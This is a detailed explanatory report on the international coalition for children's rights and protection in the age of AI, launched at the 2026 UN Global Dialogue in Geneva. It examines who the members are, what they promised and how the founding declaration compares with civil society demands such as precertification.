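# The Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence

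## What is the coalition, and what lies behind it?

The Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary group of governments and international bodies that want artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe for children and to respect their rights. Its members launched it in Geneva on 7 July 2026, the second day of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of states. Seventeen countries had joined by then, along with several UN bodies and the European Commission. Spain led the effort with support from France, Kenya and the EU, according to the Spanish government's account, *Spain, together with around twenty countries and organisations, launches the International Coalition* (La Moncloa, 2026). In a founding declaration, the members committed to developing safe and trustworthy AI, exchanging good practice, and giving children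 a say in the systems that affect them.

A child here is anyone under 18, as defined in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 treaty on which the coalition bases its work. This includes both a toddler with a talking toy bear and a 17-year-old who uses an AI homework assistant.

### Where children meet AI

The products differ a good deal, and a child may use some of them without knowing that AI is involved. The most familiar are chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever the user types or says. Newer versions, usually called agents, can also carry out tasks. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Geneva meeting, told reporters that his 17-year-old daughter does her homework with an agent and likes how it helps her manage her time, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.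 He admitted to being a little frightened by it.

An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use as a friend, partner or confidant. A fourteen-year-old who tells one about a quarrel at school gets a sympathetic answer at any hour, and the chatbot may bring up the quarrel again the next week. Children can also use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion, so a rule that covers only products sold as companions would miss some of them. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed "children deceived by machines posing as friends" among the harms he said were already happening.

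Recommendation systems attract less notice. They use what a user did before to choose which post or video the user sees next, so a few extra seconds spent on one clip can change what follows it. *Banning social media for minors* (Torres Fonseca, 2026) describes how such algorithms pick and rank posts for each user, and mentions TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat.

In school, a child might practise fractions with an app that chooses the next exercise based on their earlier mistakes. Guterres spoke warmly of this kind of product as "a tutor that never tires" for children who want to keep learning outside the classroom. 5Rights (2026), a children's digital rights organisation that coordinated a campaign statement to governments before the launch, was more cautious. It raised open questions about the long-term effects on learning and critical thinking, and asked that schools adopt AI based on evidence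 of educational benefit.

Image generators can harm children who have never used them. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the UN General Assembly, cited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had let users turn a photo of a woman or girl into an image of her undressed. She said the feature disappeared very quickly once India made clear that the app could not operate there with it. An age limit on Grok would not have protected a girl if a classmate or stranger uploaded her picture.

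AI reaches the youngest children through toys. *Aviso* (2026), a warning to families from the American campaign group Fairplay, describes AI toys as chatbots inside plush animals, dolls, action figures and small robots. Fairplay and its co-signatories urged families not to buy them during the Christmas season.

### The institutions behind the launch

Of the institutions relevant here, only the Convention has binding force. UNICEF UK's *What is the UNCRC?* notes that every UN member state except the United States has ratified it, or formally agreed to be bound by it, and that no other human rights treaty has as many parties. UNICEF, the UN agency for children, uses the Convention as its guide and presses governments to ratify and apply it. UNICEF's *Convention on the Rights of the Child* stresses the agency's presence in nearly every country. That reach is much of what UNICEF brings to the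 coalition, where it has offered to help governments compare what works.

The Global Dialogue is far younger. In 2023 Guterres convened an advisory body on AI, which a year later proposed a scientific panel and a global forum for governments, according to the UN's FAQ on the Panel. In September 2024 member states adopted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then led the work to set up both bodies, according to La Moncloa's *Spain spearheads an international coalition to protect children* (2026). The General Assembly created them by consensus on 26 August 2025.

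The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Dialogue a modest role as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and share lessons. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and does not cover military AI. Nothing in the resolution empowers it to write a treaty, and the United Nations describes it as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. Its main product is a summary by the two co-chairs. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, points out that governments do not negotiate this summary, which reduces its political weight. The summary reports what the co-chairs took from the discussion and does not commit states the way a text they had negotiated and agreed to would. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records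 that, for the Geneva session, the co-chairs included the protection of children from AI-related harms within one of four areas of emerging agreement.

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, and the next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs of that session have a slightly stronger task than those in Geneva. They must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a policy discussion noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to convene only once more. The General Assembly may extend that mandate during the review. The Dialogue's future matters for the coalition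 because its members agreed at the launch to carry their work into the 2027 Dialogue, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The coalition is not an organ of the Dialogue. The General Assembly's resolution does not provide for it, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) places the launch "on the margins" of the meeting. When Spain's minister for digital transformation, Óscar López, announced the plan on 6 July, his government said the group would operate under the umbrella of the United Nations. So far that has meant having UN agencies as members and a UN meeting as the venue. The coalition speaks only for those who join it, but Baerbock told reporters that countries need not wait for a global structure that all 193 UN members accept, because progress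 in climate policy and human rights had always required an alliance from several regions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created alongside the Dialogue, supplies evidence. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and may not work for the UN. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The consensus of 2025 did not extend to the appointments, which UN member states approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

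Each year the Panel must produce a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can describe a risk to children and how strong the evidence for it is, but it leaves the choice of remedy to governments. It presented its first report in Geneva on 6 July, the day before the coalition's launch. Tanner and colleagues list a separate brief on AI and child safety among the Panel's next publications.

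### Treaty, law, declaration, pledge

Officials at the launch spoke of rights, commitments, rules and pledges, sometimes together, but the consequences of violating them differ greatly from one to another.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It may also be called a convention, covenant, agreement or protocol, according to the Department of Justice Canada. States usually sign a treaty first and ratify it later, and most treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them. A treaty places duties on governments, and it generally applies to a company that builds chatbots only after a government has turned those duties into domestic law.

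A law applies to everyone within a state's territory or market, including companies, and courts or regulators can enforce it with fines, orders or bans. The EU also makes laws for its member countries, such as its ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) without consent. López says Spain championed that ban.

A declaration sets out principles. Under the Canadian definition, it has political or moral force but is generally non-binding, and states do not ratify it. The coalition's founding declaration appears to fit this definition. La Moncloa calls the members "signatories", but the Spanish, French and UNICEF accounts of the launch mention no ratification and no penalty for a member that does nothing.

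UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* describes the members' promise to involve children in the design and oversight of AI as a legal obligation. That is right for the member states, but the obligation comes from the Convention, which gives children a right to be heard and which these states had ratified long before. The founding declaration restates this duty in the context of AI. It cannot extend the duty to UNICEF or the European Commission, since only states can be parties to the Convention.

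A pledge is looser still, with no fixed legal meaning. Anyone can make one, including a government, a company or a school. Breaking it usually leads only to embarrassment, although in some countries a company that advertises a promise and then ignores it may face a claim for misleading consumers. On 6 July Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system a child can reach, covering safety testing, sexual images of children, and help for a child in distress. At the press conference afterwards, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether the pledge was ready for endorsement, but none of the officials answered that part of the question. The French Foreign Ministry expects the pledge to be included in the coalition's work.

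Non-binding texts sometimes lead to binding ones. The General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration of the Rights of the Child in 1959, and on its thirtieth anniversary adopted the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which is binding. Supporters of the coalition can take some encouragement from that history, though thirty years is a long time to wait for rules on chatbots.

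### The comparison with social media

The founders want to act quickly because they believe governments responded too late to social media. López made this point on both days of the Dialogue. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya joins Spain, EU and France in push to protect children* quotes him as saying, "We were late with social media, and now we face the problem again." He described a pandemic of mental health problems, suicides and bullying that had not existed fifteen years earlier, and accused billionaires of making money from children's data. On another occasion he cited the 2008 financial crisis, saying that deregulation had let financial products spin out of control, according to Mobile World Capital's *Óscar López calls for an alliance with middle powers*. France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, argues in Context's *Q&A* that AI could deepen the damage social media already does, including to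 young people's self-esteem.

The claim that governments acted late is the easiest part of this argument to accept. In July 2026, Spain was still negotiating a law to keep under-16s off social media, almost twenty years after Facebook opened to the general public. The claim about harm is harder to accept because López treats social media as the cause of a decline in young people's mental health, while researchers still disagree about how much of that decline it explains.

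Social media and AI overlap, because the recommendation systems that run social media feeds are themselves AI. But a chatbot writes its own replies in a conversation that no other user sees, whereas a feed shows what other people have posted. Governments that learned from social media to act sooner would still have to work out what to require of chatbots, and rules for removing harmful posts would help only a little.

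AI's rapid spread strengthens the founders' case for acting early. Guterres told the Dialogue that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, so a delay of the same length would now leave many more children exposed. But governments that act early have less evidence to go on. Tanner and colleagues see this problem in the Scientific Panel's first report: policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to use it. López still favours acting at once. In Geneva, a White House adviser instead stressed adoption and economic growth. Tammsaar wanted governments to manage the risks without stopping innovation, and conceded that they would have to do both "at the same time somehow".

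Guterres made a different comparison, saying "We test every toy" and that no medicine reaches a child until someone has proved it safe. López's example is about timing, so a government could follow it by passing almost any rule early. Treating AI like medicine would require something more specific. Makers would have to show that a product is safe before children get it, and an authority would need the power to refuse it. Neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel has that power.

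## Who founded the coalition, who has joined and who has not?

Only governments can give a regulator the power to keep an unsafe AI product away from children, so it matters which governments belong to the coalition. Seventeen governments appear on every full list from the launch. Malta and Sweden each appear in one account. No list or account includes the United States, China, India or any company.

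### The launch event

The launch took place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. *Joining efforts for Children’s Rights and Protection* (EEAS, 2026), an invitation from the EU's delegation in Geneva, describes it as a side event of the Global Dialogue. The Eastleigh Voice instead places it at the AI for Good Summit and the World Summit on the Information Society, two other technology gatherings in the city that week.

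France, Spain and Kenya chaired the session, according to the French Foreign Ministry. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, opened it by warning about children's emotional dependence on AI, their exposure to inappropriate content and the effects on their cognitive development. López spoke for Spain, and William Kabogo, the minister responsible for the digital economy, spoke for Kenya. UNICEF also lists Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's digital policy department, and senior officials from five UN bodies, including Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Representatives of Japan, Bulgaria, Italy and Sweden then spoke in support.

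Tammsaar co-chairs the Dialogue and is president of UNICEF's Executive Board. His country, Estonia, joined the coalition. The Dialogue's other co-chair, Egriselda López, represents El Salvador, according to the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026). El Salvador also joined the coalition.

The coalition's members promised to give children a say, but Dittmer, Candia and Dhman (2026) write in *Children's Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety* that children spoke at the launch only in a brief prerecorded video. Dittmer researches children's digital rights at Amnesty International, and Candia and Dhman belong to its network of young activists.

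Of the founding governments, Kenya took on the most specific tasks. Kabogo said the country would serve as a regional hub for the rapid removal of AI-generated child abuse material, provide practical tools for schools and child protection institutions, and share the results of a survey on children's online safety covering all 47 Kenyan counties. He also warned that many AI systems children use do not support African languages well, and that protections developed for English speakers may fail a child who types in another language. But according to Dittmer and colleagues, the AI bill under debate in Kenya contains no protections specific to children.

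### Who led it?

The founders give different accounts of who led the coalition. Spain says that it led the initiative with support from France, Kenya and the EU. France describes itself as a chair alongside Spain and Kenya. It presents the launch as building on its presidency of the G7 group of large industrial democracies, during which it made online child protection a priority for leaders. UNICEF says in its announcement that it launched the coalition "together with the Governments of France and Spain", and mentions Kenya only among the supporting states and the speakers.

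People with less at stake don't fully agree on who led the coalition. The Austrian government, which joined but did not claim to lead, credits France and Spain in APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026). Langrand (2026), in the newsletter of the news site Geneva Solutions, says Spain is leading the coalition alongside several countries and UN agencies.

Most of these claims are compatible, because proposing a coalition, chairing its launch and organising it are different jobs. Spain has the best claim to having proposed it. According to La Moncloa, López announced the plan publicly on 6 July and told reporters he still hoped other countries would support it. Seventeen governments had signed by the end of the next day. Ministries rarely clear a text overnight, so diplomats had probably settled much of the membership before López spoke.

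By November, some press coverage credited France alone. Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA* (2026) describes the coalition as driven by President Emmanuel Macron. France had by then made child protection central to a forum in Paris, so the description may reflect who was most active that autumn more than who began the work in July.

5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* calls the push for governments to meet their existing obligations "a direct outcome" of the organisation's advocacy. More than 120 organisations and experts had backed its campaign before the Dialogue, and governments may well have felt the pressure. But the Spanish, French and UNICEF accounts of the launch do not mention the campaign, and timing alone does not show that it led to the coalition. 5Rights' *Joint Statement* also calls for effective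 regulation and meaningful accountability, which a voluntary coalition provides at most in part.

### Reconciling the member lists

UN News and La Moncloa name the same 17 states. Nine are in Europe: Spain, France, Italy, Austria, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Estonia, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. The rest are Canada, Brazil and El Salvador in the Americas, Kenya and Morocco in Africa, and Japan, South Korea and Indonesia in Asia. The other accounts differ slightly from this list.

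| Account | States | UN bodies | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Moncloa, 7 July | 17 | 5 | European Commission has joined |
| APA-OTS, 7 July | 17, not all named | 6 "international organisations", unnamed | Not mentioned separately |
| UN News | 17 | 6 | Not listed |
| UNICEF, 8 July | 17, "including" Sweden, not all named | Not counted | EU named as a supporter |
| French Foreign Ministry, 10 July | 18, with Malta | 6 | Not listed |

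Malta probably joined just after the launch. Austria's statement, issued on the afternoon of 7 July, counted Austria and 16 other states, which matches the Spanish and UN lists. The French statement, which includes Malta, came out three days later. But it describes the launch as happening "today", so France may have written it on the day of the launch and counted Malta when others did not. Either way, Malta is on an official list from one of the founders, so it seems reasonable to count 18 member states.

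The evidence that Sweden joined is weaker. UNICEF names it among the 17 states that supported the coalition at the launch, but Sweden is missing from all three full lists. If it were one of the 17, one of the states on those lists would have to be removed. UNICEF most likely counted Sweden because the Swedish representative spoke in favour of the coalition. That is not the same as signing the declaration, so Sweden is best described as a supporter rather than a signatory.

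Six UN bodies belong to the coalition: UNICEF, ITU, the human rights office (OHCHR), the education and culture agency UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the Department of Global Communications. Spain does not list the Department of Global Communications, but France does, and UN News, which the department runs, names it as a founding member.

The European Commission's status is a little less clear. Spain lists it among those that have joined, and UNICEF mentions the European Union's support. France and UN News leave it out, but UN News sorted the members into countries and UN bodies, and the Commission is neither. Austria counts six international organisations, which could be the six UN bodies or the five that Spain names plus the Commission. The Commission is best treated as a member because Spain names it and Viola spoke at the launch.

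It joined as an institution, but only ten of the 27 EU countries appear on the French list. Germany and Poland are absent, as is Ireland, which had taken over the presidency of the EU Council six days before the launch. Ireland was still interested in the subject. Its AI minister, Niamh Smyth, discussed a planned European social media ban for young people with Austria around the time of the same meeting, according to APA-OTS.

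France describes the members as coming from all regions of the world, which is fair, but the spread is uneven. Ten of the 18 are European, two are African and none are South Asian. Costa Rica has not joined, even though it had worked with Spain to set up the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

Members joined with different ambitions. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, called in Geneva for a binding international framework for AI. The founding declaration is not such a framework. He presented Austria's signature as the next step after its social media ban for under-14s.

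There is little evidence that the coalition has grown since July. La Prensa's *Macron, Sánchez y Albanese piden regular la IA para niños* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, joined the leaders of France, Spain and Kenya at a meeting on children and AI in New York in September, but speaking at the meeting does not mean a country is a member of the coalition.

Signatures on the documents released in Paris on 10 November are easy to mistake for new memberships. Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter of commitments on safer AI for children, carries the coalition's name. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026) appeared the same day at a summit on children. The United Arab Emirates was among dozens of countries to sign a French declaration on AI safety for children, according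 to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). That signature alone does not make the Emirates a member, because a government can sign such a declaration without joining the coalition.

### Companies and civil society

UN News reports that the coalition brings together governments, UN agencies, technology companies, civil society groups, educators and child welfare experts. Neither UN News nor the other accounts of the launch name a company or civil society group.

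The Spanish wording is more cautious. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *España lanza con una veintena de países y organizaciones la Coalición Internacional* (2026) says the coalition "busca" (seeks) coordination with companies and civil society. CADE's *Spain launches international coalition on children's rights and AI protection* says it will seek their cooperation. France calls the initiative "multi-stakeholder", a UN term for including people from outside government, but lists only states and UN agencies. 5Rights would have had good reason to announce its own membership, but it also describes a coalition launched by states and UN agencies. The evidence from the launch therefore suggests that companies and civil society groups are intended partners.

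The coalition is easily confused with an older one that has a similar purpose. In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the Paris Peace Forum (2025) announced a global coalition to safeguard children in the age of AI, which it led with the organisation everyone.ai. Unlike the newer coalition, it had corporate backers. Media India Group lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face among them, along with nine governments and several campaign groups, including 5Rights. France and Bulgaria are the only governments listed in both coalitions. OpenAI's 2025 pledge of support was for the earlier one.

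Companies have still taken part in conversations around the 2026 coalition. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes a workshop on the sidelines of the Dialogue with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. UNICEF has not named them because the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Participants repeatedly asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards that product teams could use. They also regretted the lack of a globally recognised baseline for children's privacy and safety, which a group of governments could help to write. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also spoke at the September leaders' meeting.

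One argument for keeping companies out of the membership is that governments can discuss how to regulate chatbots without giving the makers of those chatbots a vote on the result. But it also means that no company has promised anything under the founding declaration, even voluntarily. Civil society groups lose more from staying outside, since they have no products to protect and must press for stronger commitments as non-members. They do have expertise close to the UN process. 5Rights points out that Sonia Livingstone, who directs a research centre it runs with the London School of Economics, sits on the Scientific Panel.

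### The absent states

Of the world's ten most populous countries, only Indonesia and Brazil have joined. India, China, the United States, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia are not on any of the lists, so most of the world's children live in countries outside the coalition. The coalition also lacks major AI-producing countries. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) calls the United States and China the two "AI superpowers", and the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are all American. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has not joined either.

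None of the launch accounts gives a reason for any country's absence, though there are strong hints in the American case. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist" scheme to regulate the technology, La Prensa reported. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also never ratified the Convention. But Trump and Kratsios were speaking about AI governance in general, more than two months after the launch, and neither remark is a stated reason for staying out of this coalition.

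China's absence is harder to explain. The American objection does not account for it, because China has ratified the Convention and, according to the Center on International Cooperation, responds to the Security Council from the opposite position to Washington's.

Some governments that have not joined are still acting to protect children online. The Eastleigh Voice lists the United Kingdom and Australia among the countries introducing tougher measures on children's use of social media, and Albanese argued for strong age checks at the September meeting. A government with a market as large as India's can sometimes get a product changed without a coalition. India has not joined either, but Baerbock credited its threat to keep Grok off the Indian market with ending the app's undressing feature.

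## What did the members promise?

In the founding declaration, the coalition's members promised to develop AI systems that are safe and respect children's rights, to cooperate with others who protect children, to exchange good practice, and to ensure that children's views influence the AI systems that affect them. As far as the official summaries show, no member promised to pass a law or to keep an unsafe product off the market.

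The full declaration does not seem to be public in English, French or Spanish, so this section relies on the founders' announcements. Spain's is the fullest. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública quotes several phrases from the declaration in Spanish, and La Moncloa published what it calls an unofficial English translation of the same account. UNICEF and the French Foreign Ministry give shorter summaries in their own words.

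The accounts largely agree on the substance, but the exact wording is less certain. The members may well have approved an English text, in which case the Spanish quotations are translations and La Moncloa's English version is a translation of a translation. A small clue is that UNICEF and France both write of "safe, secure" systems, while the ministry's list is "safe, reliable, trustworthy". Spanish uses one word, *seguro*, for both "safe" and "secure".

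The Spanish account also mixes the declaration with López's own views. He called for reliable standards, human oversight and age checks that protect privacy, and described plans to hold executives of large platforms accountable. Those are Spanish policies, and nothing in the account suggests that the other members agreed to them.

### The risks

The members began by describing the problem. According to La Moncloa, they recognised that AI is rapidly changing the digital spaces where children learn and communicate, and that it brings opportunities as well as dangers. They named four risks:

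- manipulation
- harmful content
- deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material
- the algorithmic targeting of children

The last of these is "segmentación" in Spanish, an advertising term for dividing an audience into groups and showing each group different material. For example, a girl who lingers on fitness videos might start to see advertisements for diet products.

La Moncloa had published almost the same description on 6 July, when López announced the plan, so Spanish officials probably drafted this part of the declaration or at least had an agreed draft by then.

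The members gave these four risks as examples, so the list does not rule out others, but some omissions are surprising. It leaves out the emotional dependence and cognitive effects that Chappaz warned about at the launch, although "manipulation" could cover a chatbot that pleads with a child not to log off. It also leaves out privacy, even though López complained at the same event about billionaires profiting from children's data. A member could address all four risks and still do nothing about a tutoring app that stores years of a child's mistakes and sells the record.

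The members named risks without making anyone responsible for reducing them. They came closest when they recognised that safety by design, which means building protection into a product from the start, requires coordinated action by governments, industry, civil society and international organisations, but with so many parties involved, each can wait for the others to act. The civil society groups behind the campaign statement more directly put responsibility on the companies that build, deploy and profit from AI, and said that parents and children should not have to manage the risks themselves.

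### Developing, promoting or ensuring safe systems?

Each founder uses a different verb for the commitment on safe systems. Spain says members commit to "developing" them. The Spanish original has "desarrollar", so the word is not a translation error. UNICEF describes a shared commitment to "promote" such systems, and the French Foreign Ministry says the initiative "aims to ensure" them. CADE changed "developing" to "promoting" when it summarised the Spanish announcement.

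What a member has to do depends on the verb in its promise. Suppose a child in Indonesia, a member country, uses an AI companion built by a company in California. A promise to develop safe systems would not cover that product, because Indonesia is not developing it. Indonesia could keep a promise to promote safe systems by publishing advice for parents. To keep a promise to ensure that systems are safe, Indonesia would have to either get the company to fix the companion or keep the product out of the country.

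The word "developing" still places some obligation on members, because governments build and buy AI themselves. López said on 6 July that Spain develops AI as well as regulating it, so that the technology is "competitive and sovereign". If a ministry commissioned a homework assistant for state schools, the commitment would clearly apply. An outsider could ask the ministry which AI systems children use in public services, and whether it had carried out a child rights impact assessment for each one. Such an assessment systematically checks, before and during use, how a product or policy affects each of children's rights.

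An outsider could check a promise to "ensure" something by looking at national laws and how regulators applied them. A promise to "promote" it would be much harder to check, since a speech or a small grant would count.

Only Spain's account puts this commitment in quotation marks, so "developing" is the best evidence of the actual wording. UNICEF's "promote" probably better describes what most members will do, because companies make most of the AI that children use. France uses "ensure" to describe the aim of the whole initiative, which is weaker than a promise by each state to achieve it. None of the accounts defines "safe", so a member could decide whether a system qualifies.

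### Cooperation and the exchange of evidence

The members also agreed to promote cooperation among everyone involved in protecting children's rights. UNICEF's summary includes industry and civil society among them. Only the members made this commitment, so a technology company that refused to cooperate would not be breaking a promise.

A few meetings would satisfy this commitment, so outsiders could learn little from the number of meetings about what cooperation had achieved. Joint action would be better evidence, such as regulators in Italy and Brazil testing the same chatbot, sharing the results and both demanding the same change.

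The third commitment, on exchanging good practice, includes using the work of the Scientific Panel. UNICEF adds that members committed to developing practical guidance and supporting governments in carrying out their commitments. Spain's account does not mention guidance, so that promise may come from the discussion at the launch rather than the declaration. It is the easiest promise to verify, because anyone can check whether the guidance has appeared. Kenya has also promised to share the results of its survey on children's online safety, which provides an early test of the members' commitments.

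Kaan Cetinturk, who heads UNICEF's digital work, said at the launch that the agency would help turn isolated efforts into "common standards". These would give companies one set of requirements to meet, whereas countries that only exchange good practice can keep entirely different rules. The summaries do not show that governments agreed to adopt any such standards.

The campaigners had already argued that "there is no shortage of principles, commitments, or guidance". They have a point, although the product teams at UNICEF's workshop that week still wanted checklists and clearer standards. More guidance would help companies that want to make safer products, but it would do little to change the rest.

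### Children's views

The strongest verb in the Spanish account is "ensure" ("garantizar"). Members undertake to ensure that children's views contribute to the design, deployment and governance of the AI systems that affect them. Governments can do this fairly easily for governance, for example by consulting children on an AI bill. They have much less control over design, which mostly happens inside companies. To give children a say in how a commercial chatbot works, a government would need a law, a condition in a public contract or the company's goodwill.

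The accounts differ on how much influence children should have. In La Moncloa's translation, children's views contribute "significantly", while in UNICEF's account they "meaningfully" inform decisions. The Spanish phrase, "de forma significativa", can mean either. "Significantly" suggests that children's views must make a large difference to the result, whereas "meaningfully" is more about a process in which children understand the question, can speak freely and get a serious response. UNICEF's word is probably closer to what the members intended, since "meaningful participation" is a standard phrase in children's rights work and the campaigners use it too.

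UN News reports that the members will involve children "not as a consultation exercise, but as a matter of legal obligation". Spain's wording is "in line with their right to be heard", which refers to the existing duty in Article 12 of the Convention. The UN News article later describes a more modest promise, that members will "push for" children's views to inform decisions.

To check whether the members kept this commitment, an outsider would need to know what children said about a particular system and what its makers or regulators changed as a result. If they changed nothing, they could at least explain why.

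### Deadlines, money and enforcement

None of the official accounts mentions a deadline, a budget, a secretariat, a duty to report or a sanction. The full text might still contain one of these, since a press officer could easily leave out a reporting arrangement. But the declaration probably includes no new money or penalties for breaking the commitments, because governments like to announce funding and a penalty would have been unusual enough to mention.

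The lack of a reporting duty may matter most in the short term. If a member publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it has done nothing or worked quietly. It is also unclear who would be responsible for asking members what they have done. UNICEF's announcement calls the coalition a "platform for collaboration, knowledge sharing and implementation" but does not explain who will run it. UNICEF seems the most likely organiser because it has offered to connect lessons across countries.

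The only upcoming date is the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027. The summaries list nothing that members must finish by then, so a government could attend with no results and still have kept its promises.

The Élysée charter of 10 November shows that the coalition has been active since July, and Aristegui Noticias describes the French initiative in November as a continuation of it. Macron called for a ban on AI that poses a risk to children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The National reports a call at the Paris forum never to expose children to untested AI models. These statements are tougher than anything in the summaries of the founding declaration, but they do not change what the members approved in July. A government that signed in Geneva did not automatically accept a text published in Paris four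 months later.

The Children First Declaration from the same day, as published by the Paris Peace Forum, argues more broadly for investing in children's health, nutrition and early years, with digital environments as one concern among many.

### The campaign's ten demands

5Rights Foundation's campaign statement, *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, is a useful comparison because it was written for the same meeting and the same governments. Its signatories ask states to "adopt and enforce laws" that meet ten demands.

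Reports of how many people and groups signed vary widely. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026), a press release dated 6 July, gives more than 50 organisations and experts. The same morning, Euronews' *International group calls for AI safety measures for children* (2026) reported more than 100 groups. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*, also from before the Dialogue, counts more than 100 organisations and experts. The two press releases are otherwise almost identical, so Save the Children probably used a figure from an earlier draft. After the launch, 5Rights put the total at more than 120.

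In one version of the statement, 5Rights Foundation (2026) listed 125 signatories, 88 organisations and 37 individuals. A later version adds the children's rights network Eurochild and Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina, bringing the total to 127 signatories, 89 of them organisations. The "100 organisations" in the 5Rights headline is therefore too high, as is the "100+ organisations" in CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. Even 89 may be slightly too high, because the Baan Dek Foundation and the Life Skills Development Foundation each seem to appear twice under different names.

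One of the individual signatories is Sophie Kiladze, who chairs the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors how states apply the Convention. Her signature makes the demands harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of the treaty, though it does not make them the committee's official position.

| Campaign demand | What governments would require or do | Closest match in the founding declaration |
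|---|---|---|
| Precertification | Companies show that a system is safe and respects children's rights before release | Commitment to develop safe systems, with no proof required |
| No exploitation | Ban manipulative design and restrict the use of children's data to train AI | Manipulation named as a risk, with no ban |
| Accountability | Hold companies responsible when their products infringe children's rights | None |
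| No unlawful surveillance | End it, particularly in shops and services, schools and care | Algorithmic targeting named as a risk |
| Regulatory oversight | Make companies meet technical standards and industry codes, and check that they do | None |
| No loopholes | Stop companies exploiting weaker rules in some countries or for some types of AI | Cooperation, with no common minimum |
| Transparency | Companies explain their terms of service in language children understand | None |
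| Redress | Give children and parents prompt, effective remedies | None |
| Participation | Support children's involvement in the governance, design and development of AI | Close match |
| Understanding of AI | Teach children about AI's uses, limits and commercial motives, and support adults | None, though members could share good practice |

The declaration is closest to the campaign's demands on participation, where its "ensure" is stronger than the campaigners' "support". It is furthest from them on what happens after a child is harmed. For example, a classmate might use an app to make a fake nude image of a 15-year-old girl. The coalition's members have recognised that risk, but the campaign's demands would also give her a quick way to seek a remedy and hold the company behind the app accountable for its part.

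The comparison is a little unfair to the coalition, because the campaigners could ask for ten laws without having to get any of them passed, while the founders needed a text that governments from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas would sign. Nothing in the declaration prevents a member from meeting all ten demands at home. The campaign statement also lacks detail in places. Its demand for accountability is a single sentence that doesn't mention penalties, which appear only in the accompanying press release.

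### Proof of safety before release

The largest gap concerns precertification. Under this demand, a company that wanted to offer an AI companion to teenagers would first have to assess how the product could affect their rights, fix the problems it found, and demonstrate that the product was safe. The company's own assurance would not be enough, because the campaigners want systems "independently shown to be safe". As the official accounts describe the founding declaration, no member would break a promise if the company released the companion without taking these steps.

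Precertification would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to produce evidence of a product's safety before children use it. Without precertification, a regulator may have to prove harm after thousands of children have started using the product, often with evidence that only the company holds. The campaigners also invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious risk can justify protective action before the evidence is complete.

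They want the rule to cover any AI system that children use or that affects them, which includes far more than children's products. A general-purpose chatbot would need approval because teenagers use it. A company might try to avoid this by barring under-18s, but it would then need reliable age assurance, a way to estimate or verify each user's age. Even that would not exempt an image generator, which can harm children who don't use it, as the Grok case showed. Much of the AI that the public uses could therefore need precertification before release.

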